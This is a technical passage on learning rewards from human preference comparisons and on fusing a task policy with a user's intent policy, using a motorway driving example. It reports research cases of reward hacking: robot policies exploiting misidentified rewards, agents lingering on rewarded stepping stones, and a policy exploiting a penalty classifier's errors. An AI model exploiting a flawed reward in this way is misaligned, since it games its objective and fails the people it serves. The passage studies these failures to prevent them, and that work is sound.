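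Skalse and colleagues also prove that Q-values give no guarantee once the environment responds differently. Suppose a lane change succeeds 90% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.9. The reward could be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or 0 for success and 9 for failure. If rain cuts the success rate to 50%, the expected reward becomes 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The same problem arises when an intent policy learned in a simulator is used on a real road.

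These results assume judgements of every possible run. With 2,000 logged drives, the user's preferences about anything the cars never did are as undetermined as their preferences about impossible transitions. A useful check is to find features that nearly always occur together in the log, then ask the user about runs where they occur separately, such as a drive with lorries in the third lane. If the log has no such runs, someone has to create them in a simulator.

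### People may judge the decisions, not the outcome

The Bradley–Terry model, as used so far, assumes that people compare the total reward collected in each run, which Knox and colleagues call the partial return. Their counterexample has two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet, and the other avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first has lost no reward, so its partial return is higher, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

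They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

regret(τ) = Σ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ))

Q\*(s, a) is the Q-value if every later decision is optimal, and V\*(s) is the highest Q\*(s, a) in state s. If the best move is worth 9.0 and the car takes one worth 8.4, that step adds 0.6 to the run's regret. The probability of preferring run A to run B is σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

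Suppose one car on the motorway stays in the third lane behind a slow lorry for 20 steps, while another leaves the lane to pass the lorry and then returns, spending 15 steps in the lane in total. Counting steps in the lane favours the first car, but a user who judges the decisions may choose the second. A learner that assumes the user compares partial returns could then conclude that the user likes the lane less than they do.

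Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret are enough to identify every optimal action, because the top-ranked runs are exactly those with zero regret. Choices based on partial return don't guarantee this. For example, suppose a car loses 1 per step until it reaches its destination. Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between equally long snippets, but the car now earns 1 per step and does best by never arriving. Similarly, if a crash ends a motorway run early, this unknown constant can determine whether crashing raises or lowers the total reward.

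They tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid after learning what each event was worth in dollars. The regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice a person actually made, so neither model predicts individual choices well. Learning with the regret model reached a near-optimal policy more often from small training sets, but with about 180 choices or more, both models always reached one.

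*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge behavior by regret but the learning algorithm assumes they judge by partial return. The fitted function then approximates Q\* − V\*, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. Using an exact fit as the reward would still lead to the best policy, but agents trained on approximations did poorly in a set of tasks. This function could be useful for policy fusion because it already ranks the actions in each state. Someone who knows it is not a reward could use it directly in a Boltzmann policy, without the planning that a reward requires.

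In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge as the model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people. They taught groups of 10 people to calculate either partial return or regret. Both groups' choices fitted the intended model better than an untrained group's did, but only the regret training led to better learned rewards. When people learned the rule in one game and applied it in another, the partial-return training still worked but the regret training did not, possibly because it was too tiring. Rewording the question also helped in some settings. Telling a user whether to judge the time spent in the lane or the quality of the driving is therefore worthwhile, as is including a few pairs on which the two disagree to see which rule the user follows.

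### Features that merely accompany the wish

In the lorry example, the data fit both wishes. A network can also learn to rely on the wrong feature when the data contain evidence against it. Tien, He and colleagues tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using simulated robot arms that had to reach a target, feed a person or scratch an itch. They made 324 runs per task by mixing random actions into an expert policy's behaviour, and a program with access to the true reward chose the better run in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They trained a neural network to infer a reward from these choices, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

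| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward, so the failures came from a wrong learned reward and not from poor training of the policy. In the feeding task, nearly all the runs approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon backwards was therefore correlated with success, and the network learned to reward that direction instead of a short distance to the mouth. The new policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was slightly correlated with reward, so the arm folded up and spun at speeds that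 never occurred in the labelled runs.

Increasing the data from 780 to 52,326 choices raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in the feeding task but only from 4% to 10% in the reaching task. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved reaching but did not help with feeding, where the network needed the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Mistakes in the labels made the policies worse while barely affecting the predictions. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

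Missing inputs were just as damaging. When the feeding network had no input for where the food went, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell to 4%. A motorway user might similarly care about road noise, which is not among the car's 26 input numbers. A preference for the third lane is much easier to infer, since the current lane is one of those numbers. Tien and colleagues tested a similarly simple case, a simulated runner whose true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, and the learned reward was roughly right given enough data.

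In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) ask for a reason with each choice. In one simulated task, a robot must pick up the larger of two cubes, which is always red during training. A standard reward model predicted 98% of choices correctly, but only 54% when the smaller cube was red instead. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the model usually favoured the wrong cube.

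Their method uses a language model to turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a direction in the space where the network represents trajectories. Training then attributes the choice to the difference between the two trajectories along that direction and penalises any other difference in predicted reward. With a second task in which the larger cube was blue, accuracy on swapped colours rose to 82%, compared with 60% for a standard model trained on the same two tasks. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the choices came with reasons. A program supplied all the choices and reasons, so the experiment does not cover users whose reasons are vague or mistaken. Still, a motorway user who adds "because it keeps to the third lane" provides information that could not be obtained from any number of scores in the lorry example.

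Changing one feature, as in the colour swap, is also a good test of any learned wish. With a network that predicts scores, one can change the lane number in a logged drive, keep everything else the same, and see whether the prediction changes. One can then change the lorries and keep the lane number the same. This requires no new runs or further questions to the user, but one has to suspect a feature before testing it.

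### Good predictions on the log, bad behaviour elsewhere

Suppose a log contains 1,000 kinds of drive in equal numbers, with true scores from 0 to 50. The learned score is exact for 999 of them and 100 points too high for the last, whose true score is 0. The average error is only 0.1 points, and a test on 100 random drives would miss the faulty kind about 90% of the time. But a policy that maximises the learned score will choose that kind every time and get a true score 50 points below the best drive's. This shortfall from the best policy is called regret, measured here for a whole policy instead of a single run.

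*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how optimisation moves a policy towards situations in which the learned reward is too high. An error that is small on average over the labelled data can therefore cause a large loss. High accuracy on new pairs from the same data does not rule this out.

Tien and colleagues measured the effect in the feeding task by comparing two learned rewards with the true one. On the labelled runs, the reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than the one learned from perfect choices (0.165). On the situations that policies reached during training, the reward learned from perfect choices was closer (0.130, against 0.164), so anyone choosing between the two on the labelled data would have picked the worse one.

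*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the problem by retraining the reward model as the policy changes, each time giving more weight to labelled examples that the current policy is likely to produce. The method improved language models on summarisation and chat without new labels, but it requires knowing how likely the original policy was to produce each example. Training logs come from many successive versions of a policy, so they would need to include those probabilities. Weighting cannot help with behaviour that is missing from the log, so the user has to judge drives by the adapted policy to cover it.

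### When one visit is enough

Giving a point for every step in the third lane works because the user wants the car to stay there. But if the user wants the car to stop once at a viewpoint, a program that gives a point for every step there scores a one-step stop at 1 and a 40-step stop at 40. Parking at the viewpoint for the rest of the drive would then earn the most points.

Giving one point to any drive with at least one stop solves this, but the value of stopping now depends on whether the car has already stopped. An LSTM can track this. After the stop, it should predict a score of 1 for every action, so the intent policy would not favor any action and the task policy could continue the drive. A policy that receives only the current state would need an extra input to record the stop.

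People can create the same problem by approving of progress. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an example with three states. From an ordinary state, the agent has a small chance at each step of reaching a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1 and leads to a goal. The goal gives a large reward and returns the agent to the ordinary state. If the chance is 1% and the goal's reward is 100, repeatedly going for the goal earns an average of 0.97 per step. If the learned reward wrongly gives 5 to the stepping stone, because people liked seeing the agent get there, going for the goal earns 1.03 per step of learned reward, but staying on the stepping stone for ever earns 5. The true reward of staying is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

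They prove that in this example even slightly mixing means and ends leads to that result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit, and that standard learning from comparisons can cause the mixing. When people compare single steps and consider what each is likely to lead to, the fitted reward includes that expected future. Judgements of complete drives should suffer less from this, since there is no future left to anticipate.

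The proofs cover only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues point to similar behaviour in earlier experiments. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching a key. In another experiment, a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle it indefinitely. RUDDER's credits don't reward such circling because they are differences between predictions, so a car that earns credit by approaching the viewpoint loses it when it drives away. But the credits don't prevent the car from staying at the viewpoint if the score itself rewards staying. A simple check is to compute the score of an absurd drive, such as one that parks at the viewpoint, and see whether it is higher than the scores of drives the user likes.

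### Is adaptation safer because it optimises the wish less?

Retraining can give a policy millions of steps to find behaviour that the learned wish scores too highly. An adapted policy stays closer to the task policy, so it should have less opportunity to exploit these mistakes. Research on language models partly supports this argument. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising an imperfect reward model harder can eventually reduce quality, as judged by a stronger reward model. However, this also happened when they left the policy unchanged and picked the highest-scoring of several outputs, so freezing the weights does not prevent it.

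Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a version of the argument. Let r be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the states and actions in the original policy's runs. For a new policy,

true gain ≥ (learned gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

The gains are relative to the original policy, in standard deviations of each reward over that policy's runs. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. It is the average ratio of the new policy's share of time to the original policy's share, taken over the new policy's runs, minus 1.

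Suppose the car's share of time in the third lane rises from 20% to 60%. Based on lanes alone, χ² is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1. If the learned wish gives one point per third-lane step, its standard deviation is 0.4 and the gain is one standard deviation. With r = 0.8, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. But if the car reaches 60% by squeezing into gaps that the original policy rarely used, and this raises χ² to 4, the lower bound falls to (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the user could end up worse off. If the car enters situations that the original policy never reached, there is no guarantee.

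This theorem limits changes in where the car goes, not changes in its action probabilities. If the adapted policy raises the probability of a fatal move from 0.1% to 1% at every step, the KL divergence in each state is only about 0.014, but over 50 steps the chance of a crash rises from 5% to 39%. Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated diabetes treatment, where the reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the original drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum improvement in the true reward.

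They then trained policies on flawed rewards in several simulations. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The limit on actions uses KL divergence, and the limit on states and actions uses χ² divergence.

| Simulation | Original policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
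| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting the actions prevented the worst outcomes in all four simulations, which supports the case for weak optimisation. In two of them, however, it improved little or not at all on the original policy. The results also overstate how well both kinds of limit would work in practice, because the table reports the strength that performed best under the true reward. Someone adapting a car to a user does not know the true reward and could easily choose a limit that is too weak.

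Tien and colleagues had less success with penalising the policy for leaving the labelled data. They calculated the penalty using a classifier trained to distinguish labelled situations from new ones, but the policy learned to exploit the classifier's errors as well, and performance got worse. This may be because their classifier stayed fixed while the policy changed, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues kept retraining theirs.

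Policy fusion limits how much the action probabilities change in each state, which is the weaker kind of protection. The method of Palattuparambil and colleagues only compares the predicted scores of five moves at a time. This is safer than training a policy to maximise the learned wish over millions of steps, but it still favours moves whose scores are overestimated. If five moves are equally good and their predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest prediction is 1.16 points too high on average. The car repeats this choice at every step, and each mistake can take it further from the drives in the log. Where a simulator is available, a classifier like Laidlaw and colleagues' can measure how far the car has moved from those drives. If the classifier can easily distinguish the adapted car's situations from the task policy's,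 the correlation measured on the old drives is no longer a reason to trust the learned wish.

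## Combining two policies and what theory guarantees

Once the inferred wish has passed such checks, the task policy and the intent policy each give the car a set of probabilities for its possible moves at every step. The car needs a rule for combining them into a single move, and the choice of rule matters because it affects the rest of the drive.

### Fusing two policies in one state

Suppose the car is in the second lane and another car is right beside it in the third. Changing lanes now would probably cause a collision, while speeding up would let the car move over a moment later. The task policy almost never changes lanes here, but the intent policy ignores collisions and nearly always does. The table compares four fusion rules and leaves out the car's other two moves.

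| Move | Task policy | Intent policy | Average | Product | Geometric mean | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.699 | 0.020 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Speed up | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Change to the third lane | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

With π₁ for the task policy and π₂ for the intent policy, three of these rules are:

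- Average: (π₁ + π₂) / 2
- Product: π₁π₂ / Z
- Normalised geometric mean: √(π₁π₂) / Z

In the product and the geometric mean, Z is the sum of the numerator over all actions, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

*Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2021) tests the average, the product and two rules based on entropy. The entropy-threshold rule follows only the intent policy if its entropy is lower than the task policy's plus a margin, and only the task policy otherwise. The entropy-weighted rule averages the two policies, with weight H on the task policy and 1 − H on the intent policy, where H is the intent policy's entropy. The paper's formula for H gives negative numbers, which cannot serve as weights. The intended formula is presumably the entropy divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of actions, which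 gives H = 0.34 in the example.

Palattuparambil and colleagues require a fusion rule to favour only actions that have more than negligible probability under both policies. They also require that combining a policy with itself leave it unchanged, because a user whose preferences match the task has no reason to want different behaviour.

Averaging fails the first test because a high probability in one policy is enough to make changing lanes the most probable move. The entropy rules do even worse here because the intent policy has the lower entropy. The threshold rule would change lanes with probability 0.90. The product and the geometric mean both favour speeding up, the only move that is reasonably likely under both policies.

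The product fails the second test. Multiplying the earlier T = 0.6 policy by itself changes its probabilities from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.867, 0.118 and 0.016, the same as lowering its temperature to 0.3. All the other rules leave a policy unchanged when they combine it with itself, so only the geometric mean passes both tests.

It still raises the probability of the dangerous lane change in the example from 0.001 to 0.10. It also can't find a compromise when no move is acceptable to both policies. If the task policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and the intent policy gives them the reverse, each move ends up with a probability of 0.5, even though one of the policies almost rules it out.

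If a user is indifferent, the intent policy gives every move the same probability. The product then leaves the task policy unchanged, but the geometric mean doubles its temperature. Probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the car slows down twice as often even though the user has no preference. Other fixed exponents don't solve this. A rule of the form π₁ᵃπ₂ᵇ passes the self-combination test only if a + b = 1, and it leaves the task policy unchanged for an indifferent user only if a = 1. Meeting both conditions requires b = 0, which means the intent policy has no effect.

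The entropy-weighted rule did best in experiments, even though it fails the first test. Sestini and colleagues trained one policy to collect red boxes in a simulated room and another to collect green balls. Over 1,000 runs, the entropy-weighted combination did as well as a policy trained from scratch to collect both, and the product came second. In a fighting game, they combined a policy with two others that had learned to pick up useful objects. The entropy-weighted combination won more than 70% of its fights against the original policy. When they wanted a character to avoid objects it had learned to collect, averaging had no effect, and the product added the new style but lost much of the old behaviour.

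The method probably succeeds here because entropy indicates when a skill applies. A policy that only collects balls has no clear preference when no ball is in view, so most of the weight goes to the other policy. Walking towards a ball also does little harm to collecting boxes. On the motorway, by contrast, the intent policy can be most certain where following it causes a crash.

### How far the geometric mean moves the task policy

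For the geometric mean, the divergence between the task policy and the fused policy π_f has an exact formula. Inserting the definition of π_f gives

D(π₁‖π_f) = Σ π₁ log(π₁Z / √(π₁π₂))

= log Z + ½ Σ π₁ log(π₁ / π₂)

= ½ D(π₁‖π₂) + log Z

Z is at most 1, because √(xy) is never more than (x + y) / 2 and the averages of the two policies' probabilities sum to 1. Its logarithm is therefore zero or negative, so fusion moves the task policy by at most half the divergence between the two original policies. In the lane-change example, half the divergence is 1.437 and log Z is −1.194, so fusion moves the task policy by 1.437 − 1.194 = 0.243.

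Palattuparambil and colleagues start from the same identity in their Theorem 1, but they replace the divergence with limits on how much the Q-values and temperatures differ:

D(π₁‖π_f) ≤ log Z + (Q\*δ + εT₁) / (2T₁T₂) + ½ log ζ

Here ε bounds the difference between the two sets of Q-values, δ bounds the difference between the temperatures T₁ and T₂, and Q\* is the task policy's highest Q-value. The last term depends on ζ, the intent policy's sum of exp(Q/T) divided by the task policy's.

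The theorem's bound can be much looser than the identity. The intent policy's predictions include the points the car has already earned, which have no effect on its choices. Suppose the car has earned 10 points, the Q-values otherwise agree, and both temperatures are 0.6. The two policies are then identical, so the true divergence is zero, but the theorem only guarantees that it is below about 16.7.

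An appendix to the same work gives a similar bound for the product, but this bound is wrong even in the simplest case, where both policies are the same and have the same Q-values. The bound then reduces to log Z, which is −0.67 for the T = 0.6 policy. The true divergence is 0.16, and a divergence is never negative.

Even the exact identity covers only action probabilities in a single state, not how much reward the car loses. In the example, the dangerous lane change became about a hundred times as likely, although the divergence was only 0.243.

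### When the car always takes the top move

The choice between the product and the geometric mean matters less than the theory suggests. In all their experiments, Palattuparambil and colleagues took the action with the highest fused probability instead of drawing one at random. Taking a square root doesn't change which number is the largest, so both rules pick the same action. For Boltzmann policies, it is the action that maximises

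Q₁(s, a) + (T₁ / T₂) Q₂(s, a)

The ratio of the temperatures, T₁/T₂, sets how much task reward the car will give up to gain one predicted point on the user's wish. Suppose keeping the lane has a task value of 9.0 and a predicted lane score of 1, while moving to the third lane has a task value of 8.4 and a predicted lane score of 3. Moving over loses 0.6 of task value and gains 2 lane points, so with T₁ = 0.6 the car moves over whenever T₂ is below 2. In the motorway experiments, T₂ could vary during a drive from 0.3, where the car would give up 2 points of task reward for a lane point, to 5, where it would give up 0.12.

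One reason for not retraining was the difficulty of choosing a weight for the user's preference. Choosing a temperature here poses the same difficulty, although trying another temperature takes no training.

The published experiments also provide no evidence that the geometric mean works better than the product, since the car would have driven identically with either. The divergence limits don't apply to that car, because they hold only if it chooses its actions at random. If two policies always take their top action, the divergence between them is zero where they agree and infinite where they don't.

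### From one move to a whole run

Adding Q-values can give a total higher than any actual drive could earn. Q₁ predicts the task reward if the car pursues only the task from then on, and Q₂ predicts the lane points if it pursues only the wish, but one car cannot do both. No fusion rule for a single state can fix this flaw.

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong et al., 2018) bounds this error. Given two policies that are each optimal for a maximum-entropy objective, the paper approximates the best policy for the average of their rewards by averaging their Q-values, Q_avg = (Q₁ + Q₂) / 2. The Boltzmann policy for Q_avg is the normalised geometric mean of the two policies, so the analysis also describes how geometric-mean fusion behaves over a whole run.

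If Q\* is the true optimal Q-value for the average reward, then at temperature 1

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q\*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

C(s, a) = γE[−log Z(s′) + max C(s′, a′)]

The average is therefore never too low, and C limits how much too high it can be. Z(s′) is the same Z as in the fusion rule, calculated in the next state s′. It is 1 if the policies agree there and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. C adds up the disagreement along the worst possible route through later states. (The lemma in the main text leaves out a factor of ½ that appears in the proof, which makes the bound looser but still valid.)

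A second theorem limits what the car loses by following the combined policy:

L(s, a) = γE[C(s′, a′) + L(s′, a′)], where the combined policy chooses a′

This sums a quantity that is already a sum, so it grows very quickly. If Z is 0.905 in every state, which means close agreement, and γ = 0.99, then C is 9.9 and L is 980. With at most one point per step, no run can earn more than 100 points at that discount factor, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Haarnoja and colleagues expect the bound to be quite loose.

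The theorems are more useful for showing when composition is likely to work. C is small when the policies' action choices overlap in the states the car visits. If two deterministic policies choose different actions, Z = 0 and C is infinite, so the theorems give no guarantee. Training that keeps policies random should therefore make them easier to combine.

The robot test fits this expectation. One policy had learned to stack Lego blocks with a robot arm, and another had learned to avoid an obstacle while moving towards the target block. Each policy, and the combination of the two, had 10 attempts at stacking with the obstacle in place. The avoidance policy never stacked the blocks. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time but still stacked them in 3 attempts. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all 10.

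Ten attempts is a small sample, and a policy that succeeds 74% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten. The two skills were also compatible by design, because the avoidance policy had earned reward for approaching the block.

In simulation, the same researchers combined a policy that pushed a cylinder to a chosen horizontal position with one that pushed it to a chosen vertical position. The combined policies brought the cylinder within 0.09 to 0.15 units of three target points, even where one of the original policies never took it near the target. The horizontal targets were one unit apart. The theorems don't cover deterministic policies, but combining Q-values from an algorithm that trains them gave errors of 0.09 to 0.19, so composition can work without a guarantee, at least on a simple task.

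Both versions had to reuse old data to train a new network that chooses actions from the summed Q-values, because a robot's joint forces can take any value in a range. A car with five possible moves doesn't need this training, because comparing five sums is enough to choose a move.

### When both policies favour the wrong move

In *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2019), Hunt, Barreto and colleagues looked for cases where adding Q-values fails. In a small grid world, they combined a policy that goes left with one that goes up, and the result did both. When one policy went left and the other right, the combined policy committed to neither. In the hardest case, one corner of the grid held a separate reward for each task, and the opposite corner held slightly smaller rewards that counted for both. The best plan for the combined task was to go to the shared rewards, but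 both original policies went to the other corner.

The same problem can arise over two steps at a motorway junction. Left leads to a road where the third lane is slow, so the car must choose between driving fast, with rewards of (1, 0) for the task and the wish, and keeping to the third lane, with rewards of (0, 1). Right leads to a road where the third lane is fairly fast, with rewards of (0.75, 0.75). If both goals count equally, the average reward is 0.5 after Left and 0.75 after Right.

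Under a maximum-entropy objective, the value of a state is T log Σ exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. This is slightly more than the state's highest Q-value because it includes the entropy bonus. With a temperature of 0.25 and no discounting, Left has a value of 0.25 × log(e⁴ + e⁰) = 1.005 under the task policy, where the reward of 1 is for driving fast. Its value is the same under the intent policy, where the reward of 1 is for keeping to the third lane.

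| Move | Task Q-value | Intent Q-value | Average | Correction | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1.005 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 0.331 | 0.673 |
| Right | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |

The average favours Left because it counts a full reward for each goal, although the car can earn only one of them. The correction comes from the disagreement on the road after Left. The task policy drives fast there with probability 0.982 and the intent policy with probability 0.018, so

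Z = 2 × √(0.982 × 0.018) = 0.266

and the correction is −0.25 × log 0.266 = 0.331. Subtracting it lowers Left to 0.673, made up of 0.5 in reward and 0.173 in entropy bonus, and Right becomes the better move. A car that draws its moves at random would go left 73% of the time with the averaged Q-values and 42% with the corrected ones.

This example also shows how little a limit on action probabilities can guarantee. At the junction, both original policies go left with probability 73%, so the fused policy is identical to the task policy and the divergence is zero. But a car that takes the most probable move still gets 0.5 instead of 0.75.

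Hunt and colleagues turn this correction into a general method. Let b be the weight of the task reward and 1 − b the weight of the wish. Then

Q\*(s, a) = bQ₁(s, a) + (1 − b)Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a)

C(s, a) = −TγE[log Σ π₁(a′|s′)ᵇ π₂(a′|s′)¹⁻ᵇ exp(−C(s′, a′) / T)]

The first line is an exact equality for optimal maximum-entropy policies. Haarnoja and colleagues assume the largest possible correction at every later step. Divergence correction instead gives less weight to later actions with large corrections, and the best combined policy would tend to avoid those actions. The two methods agree at the junction because the policies can differ only once.

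A network can learn C from stored transitions and the two policies without using either reward, so the method suits someone who lacks the original task reward. It requires no new runs if the stored data cover the relevant states. It does require training another network, so it avoids retraining only in the sense that the task policy's weights don't change.

The network also has to learn the correction C for every weight b the user might want. A simpler version learns C only for b = ½ and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b), so with 80% of the weight on the task it uses 64% of that correction. The derivation of this factor assumes normally distributed policies with equal variance, which Hunt and colleagues admit is unjustified. The simpler version still did nearly as well as the full method in most of their tests.

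Those tests arranged the rewards as in the junction, using a moving point, a simulated arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged walker. Agents that added the Q-values usually reached one of the separate rewards, while agents that used the full correction found the shared one. The researchers helped the agents explore during training, so their data probably covered the shared reward better than an ordinary log would. If the motorway log contains no drives that turn right, a network trained on it can't reliably predict what happens after a right turn.

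### Reaching either goal

There is one kind of combination for which simple formulas give exact answers. In van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, a task counts as done when the agent reaches either of two goals. They build on a result that Todorov proved in 2009 for a special class of problems. With non-negative weights w₁ and w₂ that sum to 1, the optimal Q-value is

Q(s, a) = T log(w₁ exp(Q₁(s, a) / T) + w₂ exp(Q₂(s, a) / T))

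As the temperature T falls to zero, the weights lose their effect and Q approaches the larger of Q₁ and Q₂. Suppose a driver would accept either of two motorway exits, and a move is worth 5 for the first exit and 3 for the second. With equal weights, the formula gives 4.43 at T = 1 and 4.93 at T = 0.1, and the value approaches 5 as T falls further.

The result requires that each action has only one possible outcome and that the tasks differ only in the reward for states where the run ends. Under these conditions, a car without an entropy bonus can pick the better exit and follow one of the original policies all the way to it, so the Q-value of that policy remains correct.

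van Niekerk and colleagues tested this in a simple video game. They trained one policy to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. Taking the higher of the two Q-values at each step produced an agent that went to the nearest object of either colour, without further training. For an object that had to be both blue and square, they averaged the Q-values. This usually worked, but the agent took poor routes near squares of the wrong colour.

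A user's style preference nearly always combines requirements that must be met together. Someone who wants fast driving in the third lane will not be satisfied with a car that only drives fast or only stays in that lane. The exact result therefore covers the easier problem, where meeting either requirement is enough.

### Judging the original policies by the combined goal

Generalised policy improvement avoids adding up predictions based on incompatible futures. For each original policy and each possible action, it predicts the combined reward the car would earn by taking the action and then following that policy. It scores each action by the highest of these predictions and picks the action with the highest score. If the predictions are exact, the resulting policy earns at least as much from every state as the best of the original policies. Hunt and colleagues prove the same for maximum-entropy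 policies.

This method chooses correctly at the junction. After Left, each original policy would earn an average reward of 0.5, plus an entropy bonus of about 0.02. After Right, each would earn 0.75.

The method can fail if the shared reward is further away. Each prediction covers one freely chosen move, after which the car follows one of the original policies. If both policies would turn round after one step to the right, neither prediction includes the reward at the end of the road, and the car never sets off. This happened in Hunt and colleagues' grid world. The method did better when the goals were incompatible, because the best plan was then close to one of the original policies.

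The method also needs information that may not be available. On the motorway, it must predict how many lane points the task policy would earn and how much task reward the intent policy would earn. A common solution is to train a separate predictor for each reward under each policy and add the predictions using the desired weights. Someone who has never seen the original task reward can't do this.

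Its guarantee is also weak for a user who wants two things at once. The task policy largely ignores the lane and the intent policy ignores collisions, so a combined policy can do at least as well as the better of them and still fall well short of what the user wants.

### What applies to an ordinary Q-network

The bounds from Haarnoja et al. and the correction from Hunt et al. both assume optimal maximum-entropy policies. The motorway task policy does not meet this condition, because its Q-values come from ordinary deep Q-learning and leave out future entropy.

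The intent policy fits the assumption less well because its Q-values describe the behaviour in the log. They can be far too low for a move that helps only if the car then pursues the wish well. In that case, even the rule that added Q-values are never below the true optimal value can fail.

Ordinary Q-values still have some guarantees. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) derives upper and lower bounds for many ways of combining rewards, with and without an entropy bonus. For a weighted sum of rewards with non-negative weights, the optimal Q-value is at most the same weighted sum of the individual optimal Q-values, because no policy can earn more of any one reward than the policy that is optimal for that reward.

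Without an entropy bonus, Left at the junction has a Q-value of 1 for each goal. The upper bound for the average reward is therefore 1, and the lower bound is 0.5, which is the true value. The upper bound takes no further training, but the lower bound requires solving another reinforcement-learning problem, whose reward measures how much the combined Q-values overestimate at each step. Solving it is easy in the two-step example, but on the motorway it could take as much work as training for the combined goal directly.

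Adamczyk and colleagues also bound the loss from using the combined Q-values without further training, and extend their bounds to Q-values that are only approximately optimal. A well-trained task network might meet this condition, but the intent network does so only if its predictions are close to the best lane score the car could achieve.

Experiments with ordinary Q-values suggest that the results depend heavily on how far in the future the rewards are. *LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) combined policies trained in a grid world to reach an exit, collect gold, avoid hazards or pull a lever. When only the immediate reward counted (γ = 0), adding Q-values performed about as well as training from scratch and took much less computing time. The results were worse when later rewards also counted (γ = 0.99).

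The good result is less surprising because γ = 0, which makes a Q-value the expected reward for the next step. Adding Q-values is then the same as adding rewards and involves no error about the future. The policies trained from scratch also optimised only the next step's reward, which made them easier to match. The method worked because the designers gave small rewards for progress at every step. In motorway driving, a policy optimised only for the next step's reward would react to a lorry too late.

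Vitenko and colleagues also combine Q-values only for actions that appear in every policy's stored data. This avoids relying on guesses, but it excludes any action that one of the policies never tried, even if that action is best for the combined goal.

The version for larger networks scores each action by the highest Q-value that any policy gives it, and this is called generalised policy improvement. However, each Q-value predicts the reward for that policy's own task instead of the combined one, so the theorem doesn't apply. At the junction, this version would score Left at 1.005 and Right at 0.75 and go left, whereas true generalised policy improvement goes right.

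Someone who has the probabilities of both motorway policies can at least look for this kind of mistake before driving. Z is easy to calculate in every state of the stored drives, and a low value means the policies conflict there. If a move that both policies favour is often followed by low values of Z, as Left is at the junction, its added Q-value is probably too high.

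## Changing the balance during a run

The fusion described so far gives the user's preference the same weight throughout a run. That suits a lasting preference, such as one for the third lane. But some preferences are satisfied partway through, and if the weight does not fall at that point, performance on the task suffers.

### Why a fixed weight can trap an agent

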